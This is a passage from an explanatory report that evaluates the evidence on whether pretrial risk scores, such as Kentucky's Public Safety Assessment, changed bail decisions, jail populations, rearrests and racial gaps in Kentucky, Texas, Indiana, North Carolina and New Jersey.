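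The increase in rearrests is about what one would expect from releasing more people. If both rates count all defendants, including those who stayed in jail, then for every 100 defendants, 4 more were released and 0.7 more were rearrested, or about one additional rearrest for every six additional releases. That rate is fairly high, but the additional people released were probably riskier than those judges were already releasing.

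Missed court dates are harder to explain this way. Two more missed dates for every four additional releases would mean that half of the newly released people failed to appear, or about two in five if the rates count only released defendants. Even among Kentucky defendants with the highest PSA score for failure to appear, only 30% missed court in the second half of 2013.

Some of the increase therefore probably came from people who would have been free anyway, most likely the nine or so in every 100 defendants who switched from paid bail to free release. A defendant who has left $500 with the court loses it by missing court, so reducing the use of cash bail could cause more missed court dates even if no more people were released. The people booked into jail may also have become less reliable on average, if police were giving citations to those with the most minor charges. It isn't possible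 to tell from Stevenson's data how much each of these contributed.

Kentucky Pretrial Services gave a more favorable account in January 2013. It reported that the number of people in jail before trial had fallen by 279, while appearance and public safety rates had stayed consistent. But the fall in the jail population is hard to credit to risk scores because arrests had also fallen by 10%, and fewer admissions shrink a jail even if judges behave as before. As for safety, a rise of 0.7 points would be easy to miss because the agency usually quoted the rate in whole numbers and it moved by a point or two between years. The rise in missed court dates should have been easier to see, but many recent cases may still have been open when the agency did its count. This problem later affected the first reports on the PSA much more seriously.

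### Judges went back to their old habits

The effects peaked with the jump in June 2011. By January 2016, more than half of the 13-point gain in non-financial release had disappeared. The overall release rate was lower by 2015 than it had been before the law.

"Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told the same reporter that judges were overriding the tool's findings.

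Free release was still more common than in early 2011 but total release was less common, so far fewer people were getting out by paying. Judges may have been setting higher bail for the defendants to whom they denied free release, which would mean they undid the reform by getting stricter with those defendants. Or the people whom police still booked into jail may have been facing more serious charges, in which case the release rate could have fallen below its old level even though judges were treating comparable defendants no more harshly than before.

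The break in June 2011 is reasonably good evidence that HB 463 had an effect. The decline in release over the following four years doesn't show what would have happened without the law. If release was going to fall anyway, the law may still have been keeping some people out of jail in 2015. Alex Albright's later studies of Kentucky's recommendations and its automatic-release rules come closer to measuring the effects of the policies themselves.

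Stevenson and Doleac attribute the weak response to judges' incentives. Kentucky's circuit judges, who hear felony cases, face nonpartisan elections every eight years. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they hardly notice when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. In theory, a judge could point to a risk score to defend a release that went wrong, but in Kentucky that protection doesn't seem to have been enough to change most judges' behaviour for long.

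Incentives can explain why judges departed from the default so often, but they do less to explain the timing. Judges faced elections both in 2011, when non-financial release jumped, and in 2015, when much of the gain had gone, so something else must have changed. One possibility is that the training, publicity and attention from court administrators that came with the new law faded, as they tend to. Another is that the increase in missed court dates, which judges learn about quickly, made some of them wary of non-financial release. Both explanations are guesses. If the first is right, a court might sustain the effect by regularly reviewing overrides. If the second is right, it would do better to work on getting people back to court, for instance with reminders.

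Judges in Virginia showed a similar reluctance after the state adopted a risk tool in 2002. The tool was for sentencing rather than bail, and was meant to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders for punishments other than prison or jail. As in Kentucky, judges kept the final say. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders who got such an alternative was 34% before the tool and 33% after it.

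### Racial gaps widened statewide but not within regions

Statewide, the gap in release between white and Black defendants widened after HB 463. When Stevenson allowed trends to differ by region, the widening disappeared, and she concluded that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention.

A hypothetical state with two counties shows how both findings can be true. County A books 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and county B books 50 of each. At first, judges in both counties release 60% of each group. After a new law takes effect, judges in county A release 70% of each group, while judges in county B ignore the law and stay at 60%. The statewide release rate is now about 66% for white defendants and 62% for Black defendants, a gap of nearly 5 points, although no judge treats the two groups differently.

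Kentucky's statewide gap widened while the gaps within regions did not, so release must have increased more in places where white defendants made up a larger share of the cases.

The adjusted result is the better test of whether the score led judges to treat Black and white defendants in the same place differently, and it shows no change. The unadjusted result is more useful for seeing who benefited from the reform, because Black defendants did gain less, whatever the reason. The adjusted result also leaves open whether judges responded differently to the same risk label depending on the defendant's race, which Albright examined in a separate study of Kentucky.

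On the evidence from Kentucky, a score that judges often overrode did little to narrow or widen racial gaps. The simulations had suggested that an algorithm could narrow them, at least if its designers set out to do so, while critics had warned that scores would widen them.

### The PSA, and a success story that the foundation withdrew

On 1 July 2013 all of Kentucky's counties switched to the PSA. Because the PSA needs no interview, the agency's staff could score every defendant, including people who refused to be interviewed. State law still required an interview, but it shrank from 20 minutes to three, according to ABA Journal's *Kentucky tests new assessment tool* (April 2015).

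The new scores also separated defendants by risk fairly well. Among people released in the second half of 2013, police rearrested 3% of those with the lowest score for new arrest and 23% of those with the highest. The share who missed a court date ranged from 6% to 30% across the scale for failure to appear. These early rates were probably too low, for reasons explained later, but the ranking is informative.

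Stevenson looked for a break in court outcomes in July 2013, when the PSA replaced the old score, and found effects close to zero. A more accurate score can only change outcomes if judges act on it, and these judges had already largely stopped acting on the old one. Most judges also didn't receive the PSA's violence flag at first. Only a selected group got it in the first six months, and the rest got it in July 2014. The near-zero result therefore mainly reflects the replacement of one set of risk levels with another, and is weak evidence about the flag's effect.

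The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (July 2014) had given a very different account, describing "a truly remarkable result". The share of defendants released had risen from 68% over the previous four years to 70%, and the rearrest rate among them had fallen from 10% to 8.5%, a 15% reduction. The foundation also wrote that Kentucky's judges had reduced jail populations, but the only figure it gave in support was the release rate.

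The apparent fall in rearrests came from counting too early, a problem known as truncation bias. The foundation's figures covered 56,866 people who were booked and released between July and December 2013, and some of their cases were still open when the researchers counted rearrests. Those defendants could still be arrested before their cases ended. Most of the earlier cases, which went back four years, had been given enough time to finish.

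Suppose that police rearrest 10 of every 100 defendants released each year, and that this rate never changes. Eighty of the 100 have simple cases that end in two months, and four of them are rearrested. The other 20 have cases that last a year, and six of them are rearrested, since they are out for longer and may face more serious charges. A researcher who studies the newest group early and counts only finished cases will find four rearrests among 80 people, or 5%. One who includes everybody, but counts only the arrests so far, might find seven among 100. Both will compare their result with the 10% for previous years and wrongly conclude that crime has fallen sharply.

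The foundation acknowledged the open cases in a footnote. It called them "a small number", expected arrests to increase slightly when they closed, and estimated a final reduction of between 10% and 15%, which would have meant a final rate of 9% at most. In the main text, it added that the results were continuing in cases from January 2014 onwards. This was not reassuring, because even fewer of the newer cases had closed.

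ABA Journal reported that the agency's own figures after 12 months showed increases in missed court dates and in new crimes by people on release. Tara Klute, who ran the agency, said she was still confident in the tool. She said the share of released defendants not charged with a new offence had been between 90% and 92% since 2011, and was 91% in the PSA's first year. Those figures look like ordinary variation and don't support the claim of a 15% fall.

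When the remaining cases closed, the rearrest rate for the period after the PSA's adoption rose from 8.5% to 11%, and the foundation withdrew its report. If both percentages apply to the original 56,866 people, the early count had missed about 1,400 defendants who were later rearrested. The 11% rate was above the 10% of the earlier years, but this doesn't show that the PSA increased crime, because it is also a simple before-and-after comparison, and Stevenson looked for a break in July 2013 and found almost none.

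The same report called the PSA "racially neutral" because Black and white defendants in the same risk category failed at almost the same rate. The difference was a percentage point or less in four of the five categories and 3 points in the lowest (8% against 11%). Truncation affects this comparison less, provided that cases stay open about as long for both groups. But the comparison concerns whether a score indicates the same risk for both groups, and the foundation gave no figures on whether the racial gap in release had changed.

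The early numbers spread quickly anyway. The International Association of Chiefs of Police repeated them in a blog post, *Reducing Crime and Unnecessary Detention*, but misreported the 70% release rate as a 70% increase. In October 2015, half a year after the ABA Journal article, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2015) still cited lower pretrial crime and smaller jail populations in Kentucky when it announced that it had launched the PSA in dozens of jurisdictions, including three entire states.

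## County adoptions in Texas, Indiana and North Carolina

Kentucky's legislature told judges to consider a score, but many counties adopted one without such a law. Researchers have studied three of these adoptions using stronger comparisons than the county's own past averages: Travis County, Texas; a group of four Indiana counties; and Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. In each place, courts required money bail from fewer defendants after adopting the score. The effects on detention were smaller or shorter-lived, and in Mecklenburg most of the change came at a hearing held before anyone had the score.

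### Travis County: a jump that lasted two months

Travis County, which includes Austin, has more than 1.2 million residents and was one of the first Texas counties to try to reduce pretrial detention. After a pilot of a few months, its staff began using a research-based risk score on 14 January 2013. From then on, they scored about 80% of the people booked into jail.

They used the pretrial tool from the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which adds up points for age at arrest, missed court dates, previous time in jail, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. The total classifies a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. An officer interviews the defendant, calculates the score and often recommends release or detention.

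Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, estimated the effect of the switch using regression discontinuity in time, the method Stevenson used in Kentucky. Non-financial release rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted longer than two months. Between 2011 and 2015, about 63% of Travis defendants got non-financial release and about 35% spent more than two days in jail, so the changes were roughly 4 and 3 percentage points.

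In some ways Travis County is a cleaner test than Kentucky, where the score arrived in a law that also changed bail caps and citations. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), a working paper with the same title, describes the other safeguards. The county did not announce the exact date of the switch, so nobody could time an offence around it. The booking date determined whether a case counted as before or after the switch, so a judge could not change that by delaying a hearing. Bookings did not jump in mid-January. Of 21 checks on who the defendants were and which court they went to, two showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

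The method also requires choosing how far from the switch to look. A wider window includes more cases, which reduces the role of chance, but it makes the two groups less alike and takes in more events unrelated to the score. Sloan and colleagues used a standard formula, which gave about 90 days on either side for non-financial release, and then tried windows from 20 to 660 days. In the simplest version of the analysis, the jump in non-financial release was about 4 points with the 90-day window and about 3 with a window twice as wide. One would expect the smaller estimate if the effect was already wearing off inside the window.

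They also repeated the analysis as if the score had been introduced on each of 910 earlier dates. About 2% of these false dates showed a rise in non-financial release as large as the real one, and about 4% showed as large a fall in detention. Neighbouring dates use nearly the same cases, so this is weaker evidence than 910 independent tests would give, but the results are still unlikely to be a fluke.

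All these estimates compare everyone booked before the switch with everyone booked after it, including the fifth of defendants whom staff did not score. Some had a parole violation, for example, or a lawyer who persuaded staff not to do the assessment. If the new policy affected only people with scores, its effect on them was about a quarter larger than the county-wide figures.

Poor defendants accounted for most of the change. The county classes about half its defendants as indigent because they have low incomes, rely on certain kinds of government assistance or live in a public mental health facility. In the working paper, non-financial release rose by 3 to 7 points among indigent defendants and by 1 to 3 points among the rest, across versions of the analysis. Detention also fell more among indigent defendants. The county had hoped to help this group, which is the most likely to stay in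 jail because of a small bail amount. However, the estimated difference between the groups is too imprecise to rule out that they benefited equally.

Sloan and colleagues counted new arrests among all defendants, including those who stayed in jail. Violent rearrests, which involved 1.5% of defendants, did not increase, and every version of the analysis showed a very small fall. Non-violent rearrests, which involved 10.6%, rose by about 1 percentage point in every version, but the rise was at best marginally significant. It was concentrated among indigent defendants, with estimates of 1.2 to 2 points, compared with close to zero for other defendants. If the increase is real, the county had one additional non-violent rearrest for every three people it spared from detention, a worse ratio than Kentucky's.

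The evidence that the effect faded after two months is weaker than the evidence for the initial jump. For the later months, Sloan and colleagues had to use a simpler method, comparing release rates in successive two-month periods. Non-financial release was higher in the first period and back to normal in the next. The county had trained its judges and pretrial staff around the time it introduced the score, and its pretrial agency thought early enthusiasm might explain the pattern. If so, some of the jump may have come from the training rather than the score.

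The fall of 3 percentage points lasted two months. The county averaged about 2,400 bookings a month in these years, so the score would have spared only about 140 people a jail stay of more than two days.

Advocates have credited the score with a much larger effect. In testimony to Texas legislators, Texas Appleseed (2019), an advocacy group, compared Travis County, where about 59% of defendants were released on personal bond, with Dallas, El Paso and Tarrant counties, where 3% to 6% were, and attributed the difference to the risk assessment. But if the score raised non-financial release by about 4 points from a level near 60%, Travis judges were already releasing most defendants without payment before the score existed. The gap between the counties mostly reflects older differences in how their judges treated bail. A fact sheet from the Public Policy Research Institute's *Liberty and Justice*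 (2017) also compared Travis with Tarrant, and concluded that risk assessment had significant benefits for Texas counties. Naufal, who worked at that institute, found a much smaller benefit in his study with Sloan and Caspers, which compared Travis with itself a few weeks earlier.

### Indiana: matching people who had a score with people who did not

During a 2016 pilot, four Indiana counties (Allen, Hamilton, Hendricks and Monroe) scored some defendants and not others, so researchers could compare the two groups instead of comparing periods before and after adoption. The counties used the Indiana Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, which has seven factors. They were among the ten counties in the state's pilot programme, which the Indiana University Center for Criminal Justice Research (2017) evaluated.

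Lowder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, compared 2,631 defendants who had a score with two groups who did not. The first was 1,580 people booked in the pilot year but not assessed, and the second was 3,185 people booked the year before.

Defendants with a score may differ from those without one in ways that affect release. Matching reduces this problem by making the unscored group resemble the scored group on the facts in the records. Suppose 40% of scored defendants face felony charges, but only 10% of unscored defendants do. Courts release 80% of the unscored defendants who face misdemeanour charges and 50% of those who face felonies, or 77% overall. If courts release 72% of scored defendants, the score seems to have reduced release by 5 percentage points. But if the researcher gives the unscored felony defendants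 more weight, so that they make up 40% of their group too, the unscored release rate drops to 68%, and the score seems to have raised release by 4 points.

The Indiana study weighted defendants by propensity score, with a separate set of weights for each comparison (Lowder, Ray and Grommon, 2021, *Improving the Accuracy and Fairness of Pretrial Release Decisions*). A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics would be in the scored group. Researchers often use it because few defendants are alike on every recorded fact. Unscored defendants count for more the more closely they resemble the scored ones. The data came from court, jail and prison records and included charges, age, sex and race.

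Defendants with scores were more likely to get non-financial release than either comparison group. Their rearrest rates were slightly higher, mostly for non-violent offences, but they missed court no more often. Travis County also had more non-financial release and possibly a small rise in non-violent rearrests. The Indiana result makes the Travis County rise less likely to be noise, since the two studies have different designs and weaknesses.

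The main weakness in Indiana is that matching can only balance recorded facts. Suppose some defendants paid bail within an hour or two and left before staff could assess them. The scored group would then contain few of these quick payers, and matching on age and charges would not correct for that. Scored defendants would seem to get non-financial release more often even if judges ignored the score. Comparing them with defendants from the year before helps only partly. Nobody in that earlier group could have had a score, so it would include quick payers, but the scored group would still lack them. Other changes between the two years could also affect the comparison.

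Lowder and colleagues found higher overall release rates and shorter jail stays when decisions followed the counties' structured guidelines. Following the guidelines could lead judges to release more people. But judges could also be following a recommendation to release mainly when they would have released the defendant anyway, and departing from it when something in the case worries them. The study can't separate these explanations because judges chose when to follow the guidelines.

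In The Indiana Lawyer's *Studies show initial success in state pretrial release assessments*, Lowder said the counties' tool scored 0.67 for predicting new crimes and 0.71 for predicting missed court dates, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. She rated the first score good and the second excellent. The four-county study found no evidence that courts treated Black and white defendants differently, but it found no reduction in racial disparities.

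### Mecklenburg County: most of the change came before the score

Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, switched to the PSA in June 2014 from Virginia's risk assessment tool, the VPRAI, which it had used since 2011. The switch came with training for court staff, magistrates and judges and a push to release people without requiring money bail. A change of leadership followed soon afterwards.

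Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, studied these changes together for MDRC, a research organisation. They used an interrupted time series design, with records of 93,950 cases that began with an arrest into custody between 2012 and 2015.

1. Group the cases by month of arrest and work out, for example, the share of each month's defendants who had to pay bail.
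2. Fit a trend to the months from January 2012 to May 2014, before the switch.
3. Extend that trend past June 2014, to predict what would have happened without the reforms.
4. Subtract the prediction from what actually happened.

Redcross and colleagues focus on people arrested in December 2014, six months after the switch, because the new practices were fully in place by then and the prediction was still short-term. The table shows that month's results as percentages of cases.

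| Outcome | Predicted | Actual | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money bail in the final decision | 51.1 | 40.4 | −10.7 |
| Release on recognizance or unsecured bond in the final decision | 36.9 | 46.6 | +9.7 |
| At least 1 day in jail | 72.8 | 62.9 | −9.9 |
| At least 2 days in jail | 50.8 | 44.7 | −6.0 |
| At least 10 days in jail | 17.7 | 15.9 | −1.8 |
| At least 30 days in jail | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.6 |
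| Missed a court date | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| New criminal charge before the case ended | 25.3 | 27.7 | +2.4 |

Money bail fell sharply, but the risk score accounts for little of the drop. In Mecklenburg County, a magistrate makes the first release decision just after the arrest, using the charge, the criminal record and the officer's report. Staff prepare the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only for people the magistrate has not released, in time for a hearing before a judge, usually the next business day.

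Magistrates, who never saw a PSA, released 29.8% of defendants on recognizance or an unsecured bond, compared with a predicted 18%. This rise of nearly 12 points is larger than the 9.7-point rise in final decisions, so judges at the later hearings, who did have the PSA, contributed nothing to the net increase. However, those judges saw harder cases, because magistrates had already released many of the easy ones.

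To avoid this problem, Redcross and colleagues looked at domestic violence cases. State law reserves the first release decision in these cases for a judge, so the change in magistrates' behaviour could not alter their mix, and judges had the PSA for all of them. The rate of release on recognizance was 39.3%, against a predicted 35.6%, and the rate of money bail was 51.2%, against a predicted 54%. Release had already been rising and bail falling in these cases before June 2014, and the PSA barely changed either trend. Judges may treat domestic violence differently from other charges, so these results may not hold for other cases. The same judges had also been receiving VPRAI results for three years, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing one risk score with another.

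Detention fell mainly among people who would have stayed a day or two, about as long as it takes to get a hearing before a judge. The average stay was 3.2 days against a predicted 3.9, with no detectable break from its trend. The reforms had little effect on stays of ten days or more, and the few defendants with long stays fill most of a jail's beds. In December 2014 the jail held 922 people awaiting court action, only 20 fewer than predicted. By 2017 the jail population had returned to its level before the reforms, although arrests had continued to fall.

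The results on misconduct are less reassuring than MDRC's summary of them. Compared with the predictions, new charges were 2.4 points higher, new felony charges were 1.7 points higher, and the share of defendants with a new charge within a year of arrest was 2.1 points higher. Redcross and colleagues did not report whether any of these differences was statistically significant, because the monthly figures varied too much for the predictions to be precise. The report's overview describes no increase in missed court dates or new charges. Arnold Ventures, the renamed foundation behind the PSA, which also paid for the evaluation, summarised the findings as no negative impact on crime or court appearance.

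The additional releases are unlikely to explain much of the rise. The average defendant spent less than one extra day out of jail during a case that lasted about 200 days, which left very little extra time to commit an offence. A change in the mix of defendants is a more plausible explanation. Misdemeanour arrests fell from 1,400 a month in January 2012 to about 800 in June 2015, while felony arrests held steady, so defendants faced more serious charges on average. The study also cannot rule out that release without money bail weakened defendants' incentive to stay out of trouble.

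The reforms also seem to have reduced convictions. About 29% of the December 2014 cases ended in a guilty finding within 18 months, compared with a predicted 33%. Defendants who are already home have less reason to plead guilty to get out of jail.

### Equal falls for Black and white defendants in Mecklenburg

A supplementary report by Redcross and colleagues compares detention by race within each risk level. Among low-risk defendants, the share who spent at least a day in jail was 17 percentage points lower than predicted for Black defendants and 15 points lower for white defendants. For both races, it was 12 points lower than predicted among moderate-risk defendants and about 8 points lower among high-risk defendants.

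Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be detained at every risk level, both before and after adoption, and they were also more likely to be placed in a higher level. The scores put 19% of Black defendants at high risk and 34% at low risk, compared with 9% and 50% of white defendants. A rough estimate combining these shares with the detention rates at each level is that overall detention fell from about 81% to 68% for Black defendants and from about 69% to 56% for white defendants. Both rates fell by about 13 points, so the gap stayed at about 12 points.

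Bail decisions were almost the same for Black and white defendants at the same risk level. In the low-risk group, for example, courts set money bail for 35.2% of Black defendants and 34.6% of white defendants. Part of the remaining difference in detention arose because Black defendants more often faced domestic violence charges, which keep a person in jail until a judge can hear the case. But if earlier policing gave Black defendants longer records than white defendants with similar behaviour, comparing people at the same risk level would hide that disparity.

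Black and Hispanic people were still overrepresented in Mecklenburg County's jail despite equal declines across racial groups. In 2019 they were about 46% of the county's residents and 78% of the people in its jail, according to the Safety and Justice Challenge's *Mecklenburg County, NC*.

### Why before-and-after averages are weak evidence

Mecklenburg also shows how badly a simple comparison of averages can mislead. Its jail population began to fall around January 2013, well over a year before the county switched to the PSA. Total arrests fell from about 2,200 a month at the start of 2012 to about 1,600 after the switch. Comparing the average jail population before and after June 2014 would therefore credit the PSA with a decline that was already under way. Once Redcross and colleagues accounted for the earlier trend, the difference in December 2014 was about 50 people out of 1,500, and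 most of those 50 were not awaiting trial.

Supporters of the PSA have pointed to higher release rates and lower rates of rearrest and missed court dates in Lucas County, Ohio, which includes Toledo, after the county adopted it. These before-and-after figures come without a comparison group or a test for existing trends, so they cannot separate the effect of the PSA from the effects of other changes at the same time. They are also vulnerable to the truncation bias that undermined the foundation's first report on Kentucky.

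Officials in Indiana made a similar argument about missed court dates. Hamilton County's failure-to-appear rate fell from about 9% in 2016 to 6.7% in 2019, The Indiana Lawyer reported, and officials credited their years of practice with the pilot. But Hamilton had also begun to assess people arrested on warrants, which may have changed the mix of defendants. Its staff also try to settle missed dates with the defendant before filing a violation with the court. If a missed date counts only when the court responds to it, that policy could lower the recorded rate even if just as many people missed court. The matched comparison across all four counties found no effect on missed court dates.

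Stronger comparisons are still scarce. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a later review of the research, lists Cooprider (2009) and Copp and colleagues (2022) alongside the Travis, Indiana and Kentucky studies, and reports consistent evidence that scores lead to more non-financial release and fewer money bonds. But judges in a county can order both changes while hardly reducing detention, as Kentucky's experience showed.

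### The counties started from different places

Travis County had no research-based score before 2013, so its study comes closest to measuring the effect of a court's first score. But its judges already released about three in five defendants without payment. A score could help only the remaining defendants, whom these fairly lenient judges had decided not to release for free, so even a persuasive score would have had limited room to change the outcome.

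Mecklenburg had much more room to reduce detention, since about three in four defendants spent at least a day in jail before the reforms. It had already used a risk score for three years, but most low-risk defendants still went to jail. Training and a new expectation that people should go home then changed magistrates' decisions within months. Redcross and colleagues warn that their results apply less well to places adding a score for the first time. A first score might influence judges more than Mecklenburg's replacement did, but a county that adopts one without similar training and expectations might see much less change.

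The Indiana study compared people with and without a score in counties that were testing the tool as part of a state programme, with guidelines for using it. Courts that volunteer for a pilot may be more willing to use a score than courts that are required to. Indiana has since required courts statewide to use evidence-based practices in release decisions, and this will also apply to judges who did not volunteer.

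Unlike Travis and Mecklenburg, Dallas County released only about 3% of defendants on personal bonds, according to figures Texas Appleseed gave legislators. Using a risk score could in theory free far more people there than in Travis, but only if it changed the decisions of judges who almost never released anyone without payment.

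## Large reforms with and without a risk score

Adding a risk score to an existing bail system did little to reduce jail populations in Kentucky, Travis County or Mecklenburg County. New Jersey rebuilt its whole bail system and made the PSA part of it, and its jails held far fewer people afterwards. But much else changed on the same day, so it is hard to know how much of the decline the score caused. Maryland, Illinois, Philadelphia and Connecticut changed their bail practices without relying on a new score, and their results give some idea of what New Jersey might have achieved without one.

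### New Jersey changed five things at once

New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform took effect on 1 January 2017. Courts almost stopped setting money bail. Staff began scoring defendants with the PSA, and a statewide decision-making framework turned the scores into recommendations. Prosecutors could now request a hearing at which a judge could order a defendant held without bail. Previously, except on the most serious charges, a court could hold someone only by setting bail too high to pay. The state also created a programme to supervise people after release and set deadlines for prosecutors and courts, including a release decision within 48 hours of booking.

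New Jersey uses the PSA at two points, when police decide whether to seek a warrant and when a judge decides on release. Suppose police there had arrested the man accused of shoplifting in early 2017. An officer could have released him with a summons to appear in court, without looking at any score. If the officer wanted a warrant, which meant jail until a hearing, or was unsure, he would have run the PSA. The attorney general's guidelines allowed officers to seek a warrant at a score of 4 or more on either scale, so the man's scores of 4 and 5 would have qualified. Jail staff would then have checked the scores and sent the judge a recommendation. The first hearing took place 29 hours after booking on average, and the judge had to release him unless the prosecutor asked for detention. Before 2017, a court official would have set bail, generally from a statewide schedule. If the man couldn't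 pay, he would have waited 5.7 days on average for a first hearing, at which judges rarely changed the amount.

### Fewer long stays in jail

Redcross and colleagues estimated the law's effects with an interrupted time series, the design they used in Mecklenburg County, on 1.8 million arrests from 2009 to 2017. They predicted 2017 outcomes from the trend up to June 2016, leaving out the second half of 2016, when some counties were piloting parts of the reform and staff across the state were training for it. They counted a difference as statistically significant only if the actual figure fell outside the uncertainty range around the prediction.

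Police made 15,264 arrests in July 2017, fewer than the predicted 17,444, and nearly all of the shortfall was in minor charges such as loitering. Defendants therefore faced more serious charges on average. To keep this from distorting the results, Redcross and colleagues focused on indictable charges, New Jersey's equivalent of felonies, because the number of those arrests had not changed significantly. The table gives the percentage of people arrested on these charges in July 2017 who spent time in jail in the month after arrest.

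| Time in jail | Predicted | Actual | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 36.7 | 39.3 | +2.6 |
| 3 days or more | 29.9 | 25.7 | −4.2 |
| 10 days or more | 20.6 | 13.0 | −7.6 |
| 30 days or more | 13.1 | 8.5 | −4.6 |

Slightly more people went to jail, because people with a warrant could no longer pay bail at the police station and go home. But far fewer stayed long, and long stays add the most to a jail's population. Mecklenburg's reforms had reduced stays of ten days or more by less than 2 percentage points.

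Redcross and colleagues also report that detention fell by two-thirds, from a predicted 21.9% of these defendants to 7.3%, but this overstates the change because the two percentages describe different moments. The 21.9% are people who had not paid bail by their first hearing, some of whom would have paid later. The 7.3% are people whom judges ordered detained after a detention hearing, which usually came about a week after the first one. The ten-day figures describe the same moment, and they fell by a little over a third.

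Some of the effect had faded by the end of the year. In May 2017 the attorney general lowered the score at which officers could seek a warrant from 4 to 3, and the judiciary expanded the list of charges for which the framework recommends no release, including firearm offences. The share of defendants who spent three days or more in jail rose back to about its predicted level, but the reductions in stays of ten and thirty days lasted.

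Newark's police were also cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches at about this time, under a settlement with the federal government. When Redcross and colleagues left Newark's county out of their analysis, arrests and police use of warrants changed in much the same way.

### Nearly half of the fall came before the law

New Jersey's jails held 9,235 people awaiting trial at the end of 2015 and 4,997 in June 2019, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants*. But the number had dropped to 7,271 by the last day of 2016, so 46% of the decline came before the law took effect. The pilots and training may have caused part of this early decline, in which case the law contributed to it. The PSA can explain little of it, since most courts weren't using the score yet.

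Much of the later fall has reversed. The count rose from 4,625 in June 2020 to 6,836 two years later, and in June 2025 it was 6,661, about 600 below its level just before the law took effect. The pandemic had stopped jury trials, and cases took much longer to finish. The New Jersey Judiciary reports that 78% of cases begun in 2017 ended within 22 months, but only 47% of those begun in 2023. People whom judges had ordered held stayed in jail longer, regardless of their risk scores.

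Shorter stays also account for much of the original fall in the jail population. The New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature* compares defendants charged in 2014 with those charged in 2017. The share released at some point before their cases ended hardly changed, from 94% to 95.6%. But defendants arrested on warrants spent an average of 37 days in jail before trial, down from 62. Stays shortened even though police were issuing fewer warrants by 2017 and keeping them for more serious cases, which should have lengthened the average stay.

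Black people were 54% of jail inmates on one day in October 2012 and 54% on the same day in 2018, though about 3,000 fewer of them were in jail. The number of inmates in every group fell by roughly the same proportion, so the racial make-up of the jails did not change. The average wait from arrest to release fell more for Black defendants, from 10.7 days to 5.0, than for white defendants, from 5.3 to 2.9, which narrowed the gap from 5.4 days to 2.1. The Black share of the jail population then rose to about 60% in 2020 and 2021, and by October 2024 it was back down to 55.9%. Black residents were 15.2% of the state's population in the 2020 census.

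### Little sign of more violence

The 2018 report found small increases in misconduct. The share of released defendants facing a new indictable charge before their cases ended rose from 12.7% to 13.7%, and the court appearance rate fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. The judiciary followed both groups for the same length of time, which avoids the truncation bias in the foundation's first report on Kentucky. It also warned that it could not link records as well for 2014, partly because police had fingerprinted far fewer people that year. Poor linking would hide some rearrests in the earlier group, so the true rise in new charges may be smaller than one percentage point. It is a less likely explanation for the fall in court appearances.

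Two studies used a method called synthetic control to look for an effect on violence across New Jersey. Researchers take a weighted average of several states that did not change their bail laws, choosing the weights so that the average resembles New Jersey before 2017. For example, if an average weighted 60% to one state and 40% to another matched New Jersey's rate of killings before the reform, its later rate is an estimate of what New Jersey's would have been without the reform.

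Drexel University's *New Jersey’s Cash Bail Reform Reduced Incarceration Without Increasing Gun Violence* reports that the earlier study, from Drexel University and Boston University, found no increase in gun violence. The second study, published in 2025, looked at killings of women, a particular worry because bail decisions in domestic violence cases can put a victim in danger. It compared New Jersey with 21 other states and found no significant change. Drexel University's *Analyzing the Impact of Bail Reform on Fatal Violence Against Women* gives the rate of killings related to intimate partner violence as 0.68 per 100,000 women in 2015 and 2016, and 0.54 from 2017 to 2019.

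These results make a large rise in deadly violence unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. In a state of New Jersey's size, the rates for women work out to about 25 deaths a year before the law and 20 after it, so a change of a few deaths would be hard to tell from chance. Two years is also a short period for matching New Jersey with other states.

### Why nobody can work out the PSA's share

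All of these studies measure the combined effect of the reform's five parts, so even a precise estimate can't show how much each part contributed.

The available evidence on how the system worked suggests that the score played a limited role. Most of the increase in people released without conditions came from police summonses, which officers can issue without running a PSA. Judges cannot detain anyone unless the prosecutor asks. At first hearings, the outcome matched the framework's recommendation in 63% of cases. When it didn't, the most common reason was that the prosecutor had sought detention when the framework didn't recommend it, or had not sought it when the framework did. The 63% figure doesn't measure the score's influence, because judges and prosecutors might have made many of the same decisions without it.

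The change to the police guidelines in May 2017 comes closest to testing the score. Warrants became more common after the attorney general lowered the cut-off, as one would expect if officers were using the score. But that shows the effect of moving a cut-off, which officials can do in either direction. The rules on firearm charges also changed at about the same time, which may explain some of the increase.

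A committee that reviewed the law for the New Jersey Judiciary in 2023 called its parts "interlocking reforms". If they do interlock, the score may have no fixed share of their combined effect. Suppose that ending cash bail alone would have cut the jail population by 1,000, adding the PSA alone would have cut it by nothing, and doing both cut it by 1,500, because judges were more willing to release people without bail when they had a score to rely on. Adding the PSA would then cut the jail population by 500 if it came after ending cash bail, but by nothing if it came first. A legislature needs to know what the score adds to the rest of its plan, and the most direct evidence would come from a state that adopted the rest without the score. No state has done exactly that, but several have adopted some of the other parts.

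### Maryland: a limit on bail amounts, with no score required

Maryland kept money bail but restricted its use. Under a rule that took effect on 1 July 2017, courts could set bail only to make sure a defendant returned to court, had to keep it within the defendant's means, and could not base it mainly on the charge. They could still hold dangerous defendants without bail. The rule did not require a risk score.

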